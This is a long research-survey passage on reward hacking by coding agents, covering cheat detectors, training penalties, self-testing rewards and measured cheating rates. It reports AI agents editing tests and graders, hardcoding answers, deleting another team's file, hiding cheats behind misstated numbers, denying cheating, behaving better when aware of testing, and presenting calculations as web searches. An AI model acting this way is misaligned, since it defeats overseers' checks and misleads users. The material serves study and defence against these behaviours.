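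Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and seven judges. The patterns were crude, such as answering with a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Hacking developed in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern that the policy exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6. In six further runs, the researchers picked two patterns for which exposure and one of the simpler measures gave different predictions, and recorded those predictions in advance. The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six runs.

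All the hacking in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On such problems, a response that uses a trick may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, and dividing by the standard deviation amplifies rare successes. For coding, this suggests being especially careful with an LLM judge that scores correctness on tasks the policy rarely solves. Developers are also most tempted to use a judge on these tasks, because the tests give no signal.

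The method has two main limits. First, the untrained policy almost never produced the patterns (19 cases in 174,760 responses), so the researchers had to plant them through fine-tuning. Without that fine-tuning, no hacking appeared within 300 training steps. Real loopholes in code review may be harder to list in advance than a lone brace. Second, the estimate covers only the first loophole. In three of four runs, a second planted pattern with a higher false-positive rate later replaced the first, despite its low initial exposure. A developer who closes the most exposed loophole would have to sample the policy again during training, because training changes the policy's behavior and therefore the exposures.

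## LLM judges as detectors of cheated tests

An LLM judge can be asked whether an agent passed the tests without cheating, which is a narrower question than how good its work is. Qwen's behaviour monitor does this during training, but a fall in flagged passes doesn't show how many of the flags were right. People have to read the agents' work to find that out.

### Three detectors against human review

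*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard problems from programming contests. Cheating was easy because each agent could edit everything in its working folder, including the tests, the expected answers and the script that ran the tests. The paper compared three ways to detect cheating. The first used held-out tests, up to 30% of the total for each problem, which a program fitted to the visible tests should fail. The second flagged any change to the test files. The third was an LLM judge that read the problem and the finished program, then classified the program as cheating, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt.

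A person reviewed the 27 cases that looked suspicious. The researchers only spot-checked the rest, so a cheat that every detector missed would probably have counted as honest work.

GPT-5 was a much more accurate judge when the problem was clear. On 290 submissions by the agents Codex and Claude Code to unambiguous problems, it raised one false alarm and missed no known cheats. On 18 submissions to ambiguous problems, it raised two false alarms and missed two cheats. Overall, it wrongly flagged 1% of honest submissions and missed 16.7% of cheats.

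A problem counted as ambiguous if its tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the description. One problem asked for any pair of numbers that met certain conditions, but its test accepted only one arbitrary pair. An agent could hardly pass without writing that pair into its program. Codex wrote expected answers into its code on 44.4% of ambiguous problems and 0.7% of the others. Whether this is cheating is debatable, since the tests are faulty. Both of GPT-5's misses involved tests with wrong expected answers. The judge never saw the tests, so a program that reproduced a wrong answer looked like an honest mistake.

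The good result on unambiguous problems is based on very few cheats. The paper reports 12 in the 308 submissions, but its breakdown by agent adds up to 11, and only four of those are on unambiguous problems. A judge that misses a quarter of all cheats would still catch all four 32% of the time.

The held-out tests added little. Across all three agents in this part of the study (the third was Gemini CLI), 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were cheats, three were heuristics, and four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an edge case. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 was right every time it called one of these legitimate. Held-out tests also miss an agent that copies a few answers and still fails the visible tests. But Gabor and colleagues suggest them as a first filter because they take little compute and comments in the code can't affect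 their results.

The check for changes to test files mostly flagged cleanup by Gemini. In five cases, Gemini deleted the test files after its program had passed. In a sixth, it edited the test script although its program was already correct.

The definition of cheating affected the measured rate more than the judge's errors did. Claude Code often wrote programs that solved small inputs properly and printed 0 for large ones, where 0 was usually right. GPT-5 classed 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as cheating, or 25.3% when such heuristics were counted. A designer who wants to penalise cheating has to decide whether to include them.

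Contest programs are also short and easy to read. Gabor and colleagues note that judges did substantially worse on repository tasks in the ImpossibleBench benchmark, and that METR found a false-alarm rate of 4.6% in more complex work, where the same 16.7% of cheats were missed. METR had identified 18 cheats in 789 runs by GPT-5. At those error rates, a detector would catch 15 of the 18 cheats but wrongly flag about 35 honest runs, so most of its flags would be wrong. This matters a great deal if each flag changes a reward.

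### Penalising a flagged rollout or dropping it

A training system can give a flagged rollout a low reward or leave it out of the update. Researchers compared the two approaches by training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard programming exercises. They left one loophole that let the model's answer replace the function that evaluated it. The prompt included the function's name but didn't mention the loophole.

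Before this training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. It found the loophole after 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, it cheated on about 79% of its attempts at the evaluation problems, and in another 14% it solved the problem correctly but replaced the function anyway.

With a perfect detector, which also ran the real tests, penalising detected cheats reduced cheating to about 0%, while dropping them reduced it to 0.9%. A hypothetical group of four rollouts shows why the results differ. An honest success gets a reward of 1, an honest failure 0, and a penalised cheat −1.

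| Rollout | Advantage when the system drops the cheat | Advantage when the system penalises the cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Honest success | +1.41 | +1.41 |
| Cheat | No update | −1.41 |
| Honest failure | −0.71 | 0 |
| Honest failure | −0.71 | 0 |

Discarding cheated answers does nothing to discourage cheating, as with the invalid tool calls that Cursor discarded. Correct answers that needlessly replaced the function still earned their reward, so attempts to replace it became more common, and some full cheating returned. A penalty makes the replacement less likely, including in answers that would otherwise be correct.

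A penalty also does more harm than dropping when the detector is wrong. If the detector flags an honest success, dropping it wastes a good example, but penalising it makes every token of a working program less likely. Policies lost coding ability under both methods as the detectors became less accurate, and at equal detector accuracy the penalised policies did 2.3% worse. But cheating rose above 20% in four runs with dropping and only one with penalties. Most runs ended with either almost no cheating or a cheating rate of 40% to 60%.

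The researchers also tried two detectors that a developer could use in practice. One was Claude Haiku 4.5 as an LLM judge, answering once without reasoning. The other was a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the policy's internal activations instead of its text.

| Detector | Accuracy during training with penalties | Cheating with penalties | Cheating with dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tests | 100% | About 0% | 0.9% |
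| Linear probe | 80% | 0% | Broke out in one run |
| LLM judge | About 50% | Held in check | Broke out in two of three runs |

The judge caught roughly 85% to 95% of the cheats, even though its accuracy was only 50%. Many of its errors must therefore have been false alarms, which would explain why penalties still worked and why the policy's coding suffered much more than with the probe.

Accuracy was a poor guide in another case too. When the researchers added random errors to the perfect detector until it was 90% accurate, penalties left an average of 15% cheating, and cheating took off in one run. With the less accurate probe, there was no cheating. The researchers suspect that the probe detects something that precedes a cheat. The type of error may also matter. In the run where cheating took off, the detector missed a few cheats around step 50. These earned high rewards, and GRPO strongly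 reinforces rare successes. Missed cheats may therefore make cheating harder to stop than false alarms do, though false alarms may do more harm to coding ability.

A stronger model might well have judged better, since the researchers chose Haiku for its cost and speed. Haiku struggled with long answers, comments that misdescribed the code, and replacement tests that could never fail. In the runs where cheating emerged, the detectors' accuracy also fell by about 16 points from start to end. This suggests that the policy learned to evade its detector, though there were too few runs to be sure.

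A developer won't have labelled examples of a loophole that nobody has found yet. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) comes closer to this situation by training its monitors on data from outside the environments where it uses them. It keeps the same small model but covers medical conversations and biographies as well as coding.

### How often the newest models cheat

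*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 6 December 2026) reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with a scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free up space, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

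These are some of the rates, from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
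| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The rates vary very widely, and Grok 4.7's is awkward for SpaceXAI, which had advertised that the model checks its own work more carefully. Earlier tests in 2026 found a narrower range. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reported rates between 0% and 13.9% for 13 models working with tools. But the tasks differ too much for these figures to establish a trend.

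Results on harder coding tasks are less reassuring. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested leading models on unseen repository problems in an environment that could not leak the answers. Nearly every model still tried to find them, searching the project's history and then the wider file system, mostly on the hardest problems. None of these attempts could produce a cheated pass, so a detector that examines only passing patches would have reported no cheating. Gui argues that the models learned the habit in training environments that did leak answers. This is plausible because shortcuts were common when Qwen trained without its monitor, but testing commercial models after training can't establish where they learned the habit.

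Cheating also depends on what other agents have done. In experiments with 20,111 agents, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 33% cheated in the first round when told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. Rejecting a patch is therefore not enough to prevent cheating if other agents can still read it.

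Low rates may partly reflect a model's awareness that it is being tested. In November 2026, peralice ran Claude Fable 5.2 on an unfinished benchmark that tempts agents with shortcuts (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). The model cheated in almost none of the environments, but two exceptions brought its average to about 10%, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. (Gray Swan's test had put the two models level.) In one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, its rate fell from 34% to 7% when a line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%).

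peralice calls these results very tentative, after only a couple of days' work. They do fit Anthropic's own measurements. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company's system card connects awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for the related model Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But the card offers little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

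One promising alternative to LLM judges is to plant shortcuts in tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does. This avoids the errors of both judges and human readers, but a model that recognises a planted shortcut may leave it alone and still exploit an accidental one. When peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary benchmark task with real flaws in its grader, the model exploited them.

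### When the agent's account hides the cheat

The few cheats that peralice's graders flagged in Fable 5.2 almost went unrecognised because, on a quick reading, the model's explanations made the flags look like grader bugs. A closer look showed that Fable had misreported the numbers in its solutions. They differed slightly from those in the code, and the difference changed what the code did.

Suppose a task requires a simulation with at least 1,000 steps, and the grader flags a program as suspiciously fast. The agent claims in its summary that it used 1,000 steps and saved time by storing intermediate results, but the code uses 900. A judge that reads the summary first has a sensible explanation for the speed and no reason from the summary to check the step count. Even a judge that can see the code could miss the discrepancy, as the human reader nearly did, unless it checks each stated value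 against the program.

Asking the agent whether it cheated doesn't solve the problem either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same test, gives cheating rates of 7.8% to 14.1% and adds that reading the models' chains of thought didn't reveal every case. The Institute cautions that this behaviour doesn't imply a human-like intention to deceive, but a false account misleads a judge with or without that intention.

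An account can also mislead by leaving something out. The agent that deleted another team's file finished without filing a report, so there was no false statement for a judge to catch. The failed searches in Gui's experiment might not appear in a final message or a patch. A judge can find such cases only by reading the record of what the agent did.

A false explanation can lead to a worse grader as well as a wrong verdict, because developers routinely inspect flagged rollouts and loosen a detector that seems to raise false alarms. If peralice's first impression had led to such a change in a training system, the developer would have loosened a detector that was right, and later updates would have rewarded both the cheat and the explanation that concealed it.

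## Rewarding agents for testing their own work

Detectors and behaviour monitors lower the reward for faked work. A grader can also raise the reward when an agent tests its work and finds its own mistakes. The main difficulty is that the agent writes both the program and the test, so it can earn this reward from a poorly designed grader with a test that almost any program would pass.

### Credit for each round of writing and checking

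In *ReVeal*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter language model on 11,151 programming-contest problems. In each round, the model writes a program and then test cases for it, each with an input and an expected output. A Python interpreter runs the tests, and the model reads the results before starting the next round.

The reward has three parts. The outcome reward is five times the fraction of hidden tests that the final program passes, plus 1 if the output has the right format or minus 1 if it doesn't. The generation reward for the first program is the fraction of hidden tests it passes, and for each later program it is the change in that fraction from the previous program. The verification reward for each set of self-written tests is the share of them that a known correct solution passes.

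A self-written test can be wrong, because the model has to work out the expected output itself. During training, Jin and colleagues therefore run each test on the known solution first. If that solution fails the test, the model learns only that the test case was wrong. After training, there is no known solution to check tests against, so incorrect tests run too.

ReVeal also divides the credit more finely than GRPO, which gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Suppose the first program passes 40% of the hidden tests, three of the model's four test cases are right, and the revised program passes 90%. With correct formatting, the outcome reward is 1 + 5 × 0.9 = 5.5, and each part of the rollout gets this credit:

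| Part of the rollout | Its own reward | Reward from the next program | Total with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 0.40 | none | 5.90 |
| Self-written tests | 0.75 | 0.50 | 6.75 |
| Revised program | 0.50 | none | 6.00 |

A second model then subtracts the total it predicted at each point, so a high total in one row doesn't by itself favour that part of the rollout. The tests get credit for the improvement that followed them, but the first program doesn't, so the coding model can't gain by writing a poor program and then repairing it.

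On recent problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the trained model solved 34.8% after one round, 36.7% after three and 38.7% after 25, although its training had stopped at three rounds. The last 22 rounds added about as much as the second and third together. The same base model solved 32.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning without rounds. When the base model went through the same rounds without further training, it peaked at 32.8% after five and fell to 31.8% after eight.

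Jin and colleagues also trained versions without some of the rewards. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after eight rounds.

| Rewards used in training | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 36.1 | 27.4 |
| Outcome and verification | 36.8 | 27.8 |
| Outcome and generation | 38.0 | 28.2 |
| All three | 37.7 | 30.4 |

The verification reward helped on CodeContests, but on LiveCodeBench the model scored 0.3 points higher without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, the reward has a weakness, because it measures only whether a test is correct, and the easiest way to write a correct test is to choose an input with an obvious answer. The generation reward partly corrects for this, since a test that exposes no fault gives the model nothing to fix.

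### Tests that separate right programs from wrong ones

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) deals with trivial tests directly. Its system, CURE, trains one model to write both programs and tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and the training system runs every program against all of these tests and the problem's existing ones. It treats a program as correct if it passes all the existing tests, so CURE needs some trusted tests but no reference solution.

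The reward for a self-written test $u$ is

$$R(u) = \begin{cases} \text{number of wrong programs that fail } u & \text{if every correct program passes } u \\ -\,\text{number of wrong programs that pass } u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A simpler reward would give 1 point to any test that every correct program passes. Suppose that 6 of the 16 programs are correct and 10 are wrong:

| Test | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Simple reward | CURE's reward |
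|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 6 | 3 | 1 | +7 |
| Trivial | 6 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong expected output | 2 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Impossible to pass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simple reward is the same for the demanding test and the trivial one. Training would favour the trivial test, because the model is less likely to get its expected output wrong. Rewarding a model for passing its own tests would be worse still, because it could then get the reward for a wrong program by writing a trivial test. CURE's reward also has a flaw, in that it is the same for an impossible test as for a trivial one. Neither test does much harm when the model uses its tests to choose between programs, though, since each gives every program the same result.

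Wang and colleagues derive their reward from this use of tests. If the model picks the program that passes the most self-written tests, writing more tests makes the choice reliable only if

$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}$$

is above zero. Here $p_u$ is the probability that a test is right, $p_{01}$ the probability that a wrong program passes a right test, and $p_{00}$ the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test. The simple reward works only on $p_u$. In a comparison over 100 training steps, it left $p_{01}$ at 42.2% and $p_{00}$ at 14.7%, while CURE's reward brought them to 36.5% and 9.1%. If 80% of the tests were right in both cases (an invented figure), $\mu$ would be 0.43 and 0.49. By the formula in the paper, the model with the simple reward would then need about 28% more tests for the same guaranteed reliability.

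After training on 4,500 contest problems, two Qwen2.5 models wrote far better tests and somewhat better programs. Averaged over five benchmarks, the share of correct tests rose by 37.8 percentage points and the share of problems solved in one attempt rose by 5.3 points. When the models used 16 tests to choose among 16 programs, the share of problems solved rose by 9.0 points. The larger gain in tests makes sense because a test needs the right answer for only one input, while a program needs it for every input.

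### The same two rollouts in a different order

The reward for self-testing depends heavily on what the grader measures. Suppose two agents fix the leap-year rule from the first section, and both patches pass the hidden tests. Agent A writes a test that checks that 2024 is a leap year and runs it four times. Agent B writes a test that checks that 1900 is not a leap year and 2000 is, and runs it once.

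The grader keeps four faulty versions of the function. The first treats every fourth year as a leap year, the second no century year, the third no year at all, and the fourth every year. Agent A's test catches only the third. Agent B's test catches all four, because its check on 1900 exposes the first and fourth and its check on 2000 exposes the second and third.

| Reward for testing | Agent A | Agent B |
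|---|---|---|
| 0.05 for each test run, up to 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 times the share of planted bugs caught | 0.05 | 0.20 |

If the rest of the reward is equal, a policy rewarded for running tests learns to run a weak test often, while one rewarded for catching planted bugs learns to write a strong test. Rewarding caught bugs works only if the grader also checks that the correct function passes the test. Otherwise, a test that always fails would count as catching every planted bug.

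### Planted bugs in real projects

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, automated the planting of bugs for repository tasks. The policy, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, submits a patch together with a test. Claude Opus 4.8 and a set of fixed rules then alter the patch in small ways, for example by shifting a boundary, and the hidden tests confirm which altered versions are really wrong. Failed patches from other attempts at the same task join the collection. The reward is

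$$R = 3.0\,C + 1.0\,V + 0.4\,E + 0.2\,P$$

where $C$ is 1 if the patch passes the hidden tests and 0 otherwise. $V$ starts as the share of wrong versions that the agent's test catches, with a bonus of 0.5 for catching all of them. It loses 0.5 if the test accepts a wrong patch by the agent and 0.25 if it rejects a right one. $E$ and $P$ reward sensible edit locations and reproducing the bug before fixing it. Since all the terms other than correctness can differ by at most 2.6, a correct patch always earns more than a wrong one.

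Mohsin and colleagues compared several rewards on 270 SWE-bench Verified issues that they had kept out of training. The last column gives the share of correct patches among those that passed the agent's tests.

| Training | Issues solved at the first attempt (%) | Accepted patches that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.2 | 26.8 |
| Correctness only | 39.6 | 28.5 |
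| Correctness and planted bugs | 40.7 | 38.4 |
| The same, with extra credit for useful assertions | 43.0 | 41.7 |

A reward for correctness alone encouraged slightly better testing. On a fixed set of patches, the share of wrong ones that the agent's tests rejected rose from 73.0% to 78.0% with this reward and to 87.4% with the full reward. The figures in the table's last column remain low, probably because wrong patches far outnumbered right ones.

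The extra credit in the last row goes to the specific lines of a test that catch a bug. If two assertions catch the same bug, they share the credit, so a redundant assertion earns less than one that catches a bug the others miss. *MIST-RL* (2026) applies a stricter version of this idea to whole tests, rewarding only those that catch bugs the earlier tests missed and penalising redundant ones. After reinforcement learning, the median test by Mohsin and colleagues' agent contained 11 assertions, up from none, and had fewer lines.

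The grader counts a planted bug as caught only if an assertion fails, not if the test crashes. When Mohsin and colleagues also gave credit for crashes, the share of issues solved dropped from 43.0% to 39.6%, the same as with no reward for testing.

Planted bugs are also easier to catch than real mistakes. The trained agent's tests rejected 91% of faulty versions made with familiar rules, but only 74% of wrong patches that other systems had written as real attempts at a fix. A high score on planted bugs therefore overstates how well the tests protect against real mistakes.

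### A controller that kept testing

Rewards for checking can go badly wrong when they accumulate over a session. In a student project for a Stanford course, a controller network with about 7,000 parameters learned to direct the repair of short Python programs. In each attempt, it took up to 20 steps, choosing one of eight actions at each step, such as editing the program, generating a test, running the tests or finishing. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, whose weights stayed fixed, wrote the edits and tests.

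The students compared three rewards. The plain one gave 1 point for finishing with all the visible tests passing. The second subtracted a little for tokens and test runs. The third added eight small bonuses and penalties to the plain reward to encourage checking. For example, the controller earned 0.02 for running the tests after an edit, 0.05 for a new valid test and 0.10 for a new test that caught an existing bug, and it lost 0.05 for finishing without testing. The students had expected the third reward to make the controller disciplined about checking its own work.

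| Reward | Problems solved (%) | Steps spent running tests (%) | Steps on which it chose to finish (%) | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 73.6 | 9 | 15 | 6.4 |
| Success minus cost | 78.2 | 8 | 19 | 5.2 |
| Success plus bonuses for checking | 0 | 31 | 4 | 14.5 |

With the bonuses, the controller scored zero in all five training runs. In four of them, it solved at least 80% of a small sample early in training, before it learned to collect bonuses and avoid finishing. The bonus for catching an existing bug may have made this worse, because the controller could earn it only while the program was still broken. The students had already closed one loophole by rewarding only the first test run after each edit, but the controller exploited other bonuses.

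The reward doesn't fully explain the result, though. The controller would have earned more by collecting bonuses for 19 steps and then finishing with a working program, so it hadn't learned to maximise even this reward. It also seems to have taken its most likely action at each step in the final evaluation. If so, a controller that rarely chose to finish could score zero because it never submitted its code, even if the code worked.

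This small student project used 29 evaluation problems and had no experiment that removed the bonuses one at a time. A single call to the unchanged Qwen model solved 79.3% of the problems, more than any of the controllers. The project is useful mainly because the controller's choices are easy to read. SWE-1.6's excessive self-verification was much milder and arose without any known bonus for checking.

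The designs that worked limit how much reward an agent can earn by checking its work. ReVeal's verification reward is a proportion, so writing more tests doesn't raise it, and Mohsin and colleagues keep all their extra terms below the value of a correct patch. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and rewards debugging behaviour only in comparison with other attempts that had the same test result. The policy itself judges which attempt was better, and its preferences become a small, bounded bonus, so a failed attempt can't score higher than a successful one however diligently the agent tests. Wu and colleagues report consistent improvements on repository tasks for Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

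### Stopping after an easy test

*Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes almost the opposite habit, which Fu noticed while training and evaluating large coding agents. The agent guesses in its chain of thought which tests the evaluation will run, writes a couple of easy tests, and ends the session as soon as they pass. It leaves edge cases untested, and the program doesn't do what the task required.

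Fu argues that this is not reward hacking, because the agent does what it thinks will be just enough without using a loophole. It doesn't rewrite assertions, store the expected answers in its code or tamper with the grader. Under the broader definition from the first section, it is reward hacking only if the hidden tests are as shallow as the agent expects, since it is then rewarded for unfinished work. Otherwise it fails the tests and gains nothing. Fu's distinction is useful in practice either way, because a behaviour monitor that looks for altered tests or copied fixes would miss this behaviour.

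This is one practitioner's observation, and Fu says the cause is still unclear. He reports that the habit tends to get worse in larger, more capable models. He says better fine-tuning examples, or a crude loop that forces the agent to continue, can reduce it considerably.

He illustrates the habit with an example from Google DeepMind's research on MONA, a training method. An agent that must write its test before its program learns to test only that an empty list gives an empty list. It then writes a program that always returns an empty list, which passes the test but fails on almost every other input, even though the test itself is correct.

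A grader couldn't prevent this by treating tests with empty lists as trivial, because the same input can make a useless test for one task and an excellent one for another. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng et al., 2026) describes a Django issue in which the agent's first patch checked an argument's type only if the argument wasn't empty, so it didn't check empty lists. A test with an empty list exposed the mistake, and the agent corrected it. A grader therefore has to run a test on wrong programs to find out whether it is useful.

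### Whether agents' own tests improve the result

This effort would be wasted if agents solved just as many tasks without writing tests. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 sessions on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Because these models differ in many other ways, Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions for four models, asking two to write tests and two not to.

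| Model | Instruction | Issues solved, of 500 | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in issues solved was statistically significant. For three of the models, tests seem to have affected the cost of a session far more than its result. But both models that stopped writing tests solved slightly fewer issues, and for Kimi the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2. The agents could still run the project's existing tests or try code on the command line, so the study doesn't show that they could do without checking their work. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may write more useful tests.

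The content of the tests may explain why they made so little difference. All five models that wrote enough tests to analyse used more print statements than assertions. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote tests for an issue and solved it, those tests contained an average of 20 print statements and 5 assertions. Printing a value can help an agent understand a bug, but the agent still has to notice that the value is wrong. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents in real projects were more likely than other contributors to use mocks, which are simple stand-ins for real components. Tests with mocks may be easier to generate, but they can miss faults in how the real components work together.

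Telling an agent to check again doesn't necessarily help either. In an experiment by Mohsin and colleagues, an untrained agent submitted a patch and then audited it up to three times, running tests and revising as it saw fit. It used 4.6 times as many steps as an agent that made a single attempt, but solved 184 of 500 issues compared with 189. Between 78% and 85% of the audits changed no code. This seems to conflict with Fu's report that forcing an agent to continue helps. The difference may be that Fu was describing long tasks that agents had left unfinished, where doing more work is useful. An agent that has misunderstood a bug is likely to repeat the misunderstanding in its audit.

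Tao and colleagues tried to break this link by having one agent write the test and another fix the bug. The repair agent sees the test's result but can't change the test. Without a test, an untrained Qwen repair agent solved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified. The table shows its results when it could revise its patch after running a test from each source.

| Who wrote the test | Issues solved (%) |
|---|---|
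| Untrained Qwen model | 57.3 |
| Qwen model trained to write tests | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3 |
| The benchmark's own developers' tests | 69.4 |

Poor tests were worse than none, presumably because the repair agent changed working code to satisfy a mistaken requirement. Only 22.2% of the untrained model's tests failed on the original code and passed on the official fix. Training raised this to 62.2%. A test earned a reward only if it met both conditions. The reward was then 0.2, 0.5 or 1, depending on how well the test separated correct patches from incorrect ones. Longer rollouts could lose half of their reward.

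When Tao and colleagues also trained the repair agent, the pair solved 72.6% of issues, compared with 68.3% for the trained repair agent without a test. That gain includes the benefit of extra computation. Rewarding a fix equally whether it came at the first attempt or after feedback made the agent's first attempts less successful. They solved 66.4% of issues, compared with 68.7% after ordinary training. The agent may have learned to rely on the test to find its mistakes. Tao and colleagues recovered most of the loss by giving 1.5 points for a correct first patch and 1 point for a correct revision.

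## Habits that spread beyond the task: GPT-5.1 and reward-seeking

Most of the habits described so far, such as writing extra tests or reasoning in code comments, appeared in the work that the grader scored, but a faulty reward can also produce habits that ordinary users see in conversation. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its browser tool to do arithmetic and presented this as a web search. OpenAI traced this habit, which it calls *calculator hacking*, to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool.

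### Arithmetic presented as a search

Suppose a user asks for 17% of 2,450. The model could work this out directly, but a model with this habit types the calculation into the browser tool and presents it as a search. The answer, 416.5, is correct, but the user may believe that the model checked a source.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to detect such a habit. OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes identifying details and the last reply, and has a new model write its own reply. An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on OpenAI's list. Applied to GPT-5.1 in hindsight, the audit would have found calculator hacking before release. OpenAI studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, and calculator hacking was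 the only new kind of misalignment it identified. Its rate in GPT-5.1 was the highest of any misaligned behaviour in the study. Detecting a new habit before release would be stronger evidence for the method, but the result suggests that ordinary conversations can expose a habit that purpose-built tests miss.

The habit also appeared in GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) added a category called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" to the deceptive behaviours it tracks. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that their simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the rate after release was 35.2, or about one turn in 2,800. This was the largest error among the 20 behaviours they forecast. They attribute it mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, rather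 than changes in what users asked. A slightly unrealistic copy of a tool may therefore be enough to hide habits that involve it.

In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) again estimated rates of deceptive behaviour but cautioned that the estimates probably had a meaningful bias. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported no calculator hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulation, which OpenAI had improved by then. This result can't show that the habit has disappeared, because the method once underestimated it by a factor of 21.

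The bug resembles a reward for running tests, because both reward using a tool regardless of what the tool finds. Rewarding output inspection has the same weakness. If a grader gives credit for opening a web page after the last edit, an agent can earn that credit by loading the page, even if it ignores what the page displays.

When every answer in a group is correct, dividing by the standard deviation can turn even a tiny bonus for a pointless browser call into a large advantage. Training then also reinforces any sentence that describes the call as a search.

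But GPT-5.1's habit came from a bug, not from a grader for code. Designers who reward testing on purpose can at least check what the tests catch, as Mohsin and colleagues did with planted bugs. A coding agent that only pretends to inspect its page may also fail the hidden tests. The case shows that rewarding superficial tool use can produce a misleading habit in a released product, but it is weak evidence of how often this would happen with a grader that also scores the result.

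### Two copies with opposite beliefs

GPT-5.1's habit involved one tool. A policy could also learn a more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Their study, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, measures how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

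Reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped, which it may have learned to do without any notion of a grader. A reward-seeker can behave well as long as it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour. In one of the paper's tests, the user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 answered 4.

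Normally a reward-seeker is hard to spot, because a sensible grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore change what the model believes about the grader. For a question of coding style, the method works like this:

1. A language model writes about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and papers, set in a world where OpenAI's code grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python). It writes a matching set in which another party, for example OpenAI's leadership, prefers the longer for-loops.
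2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on both sets. They fine-tune a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
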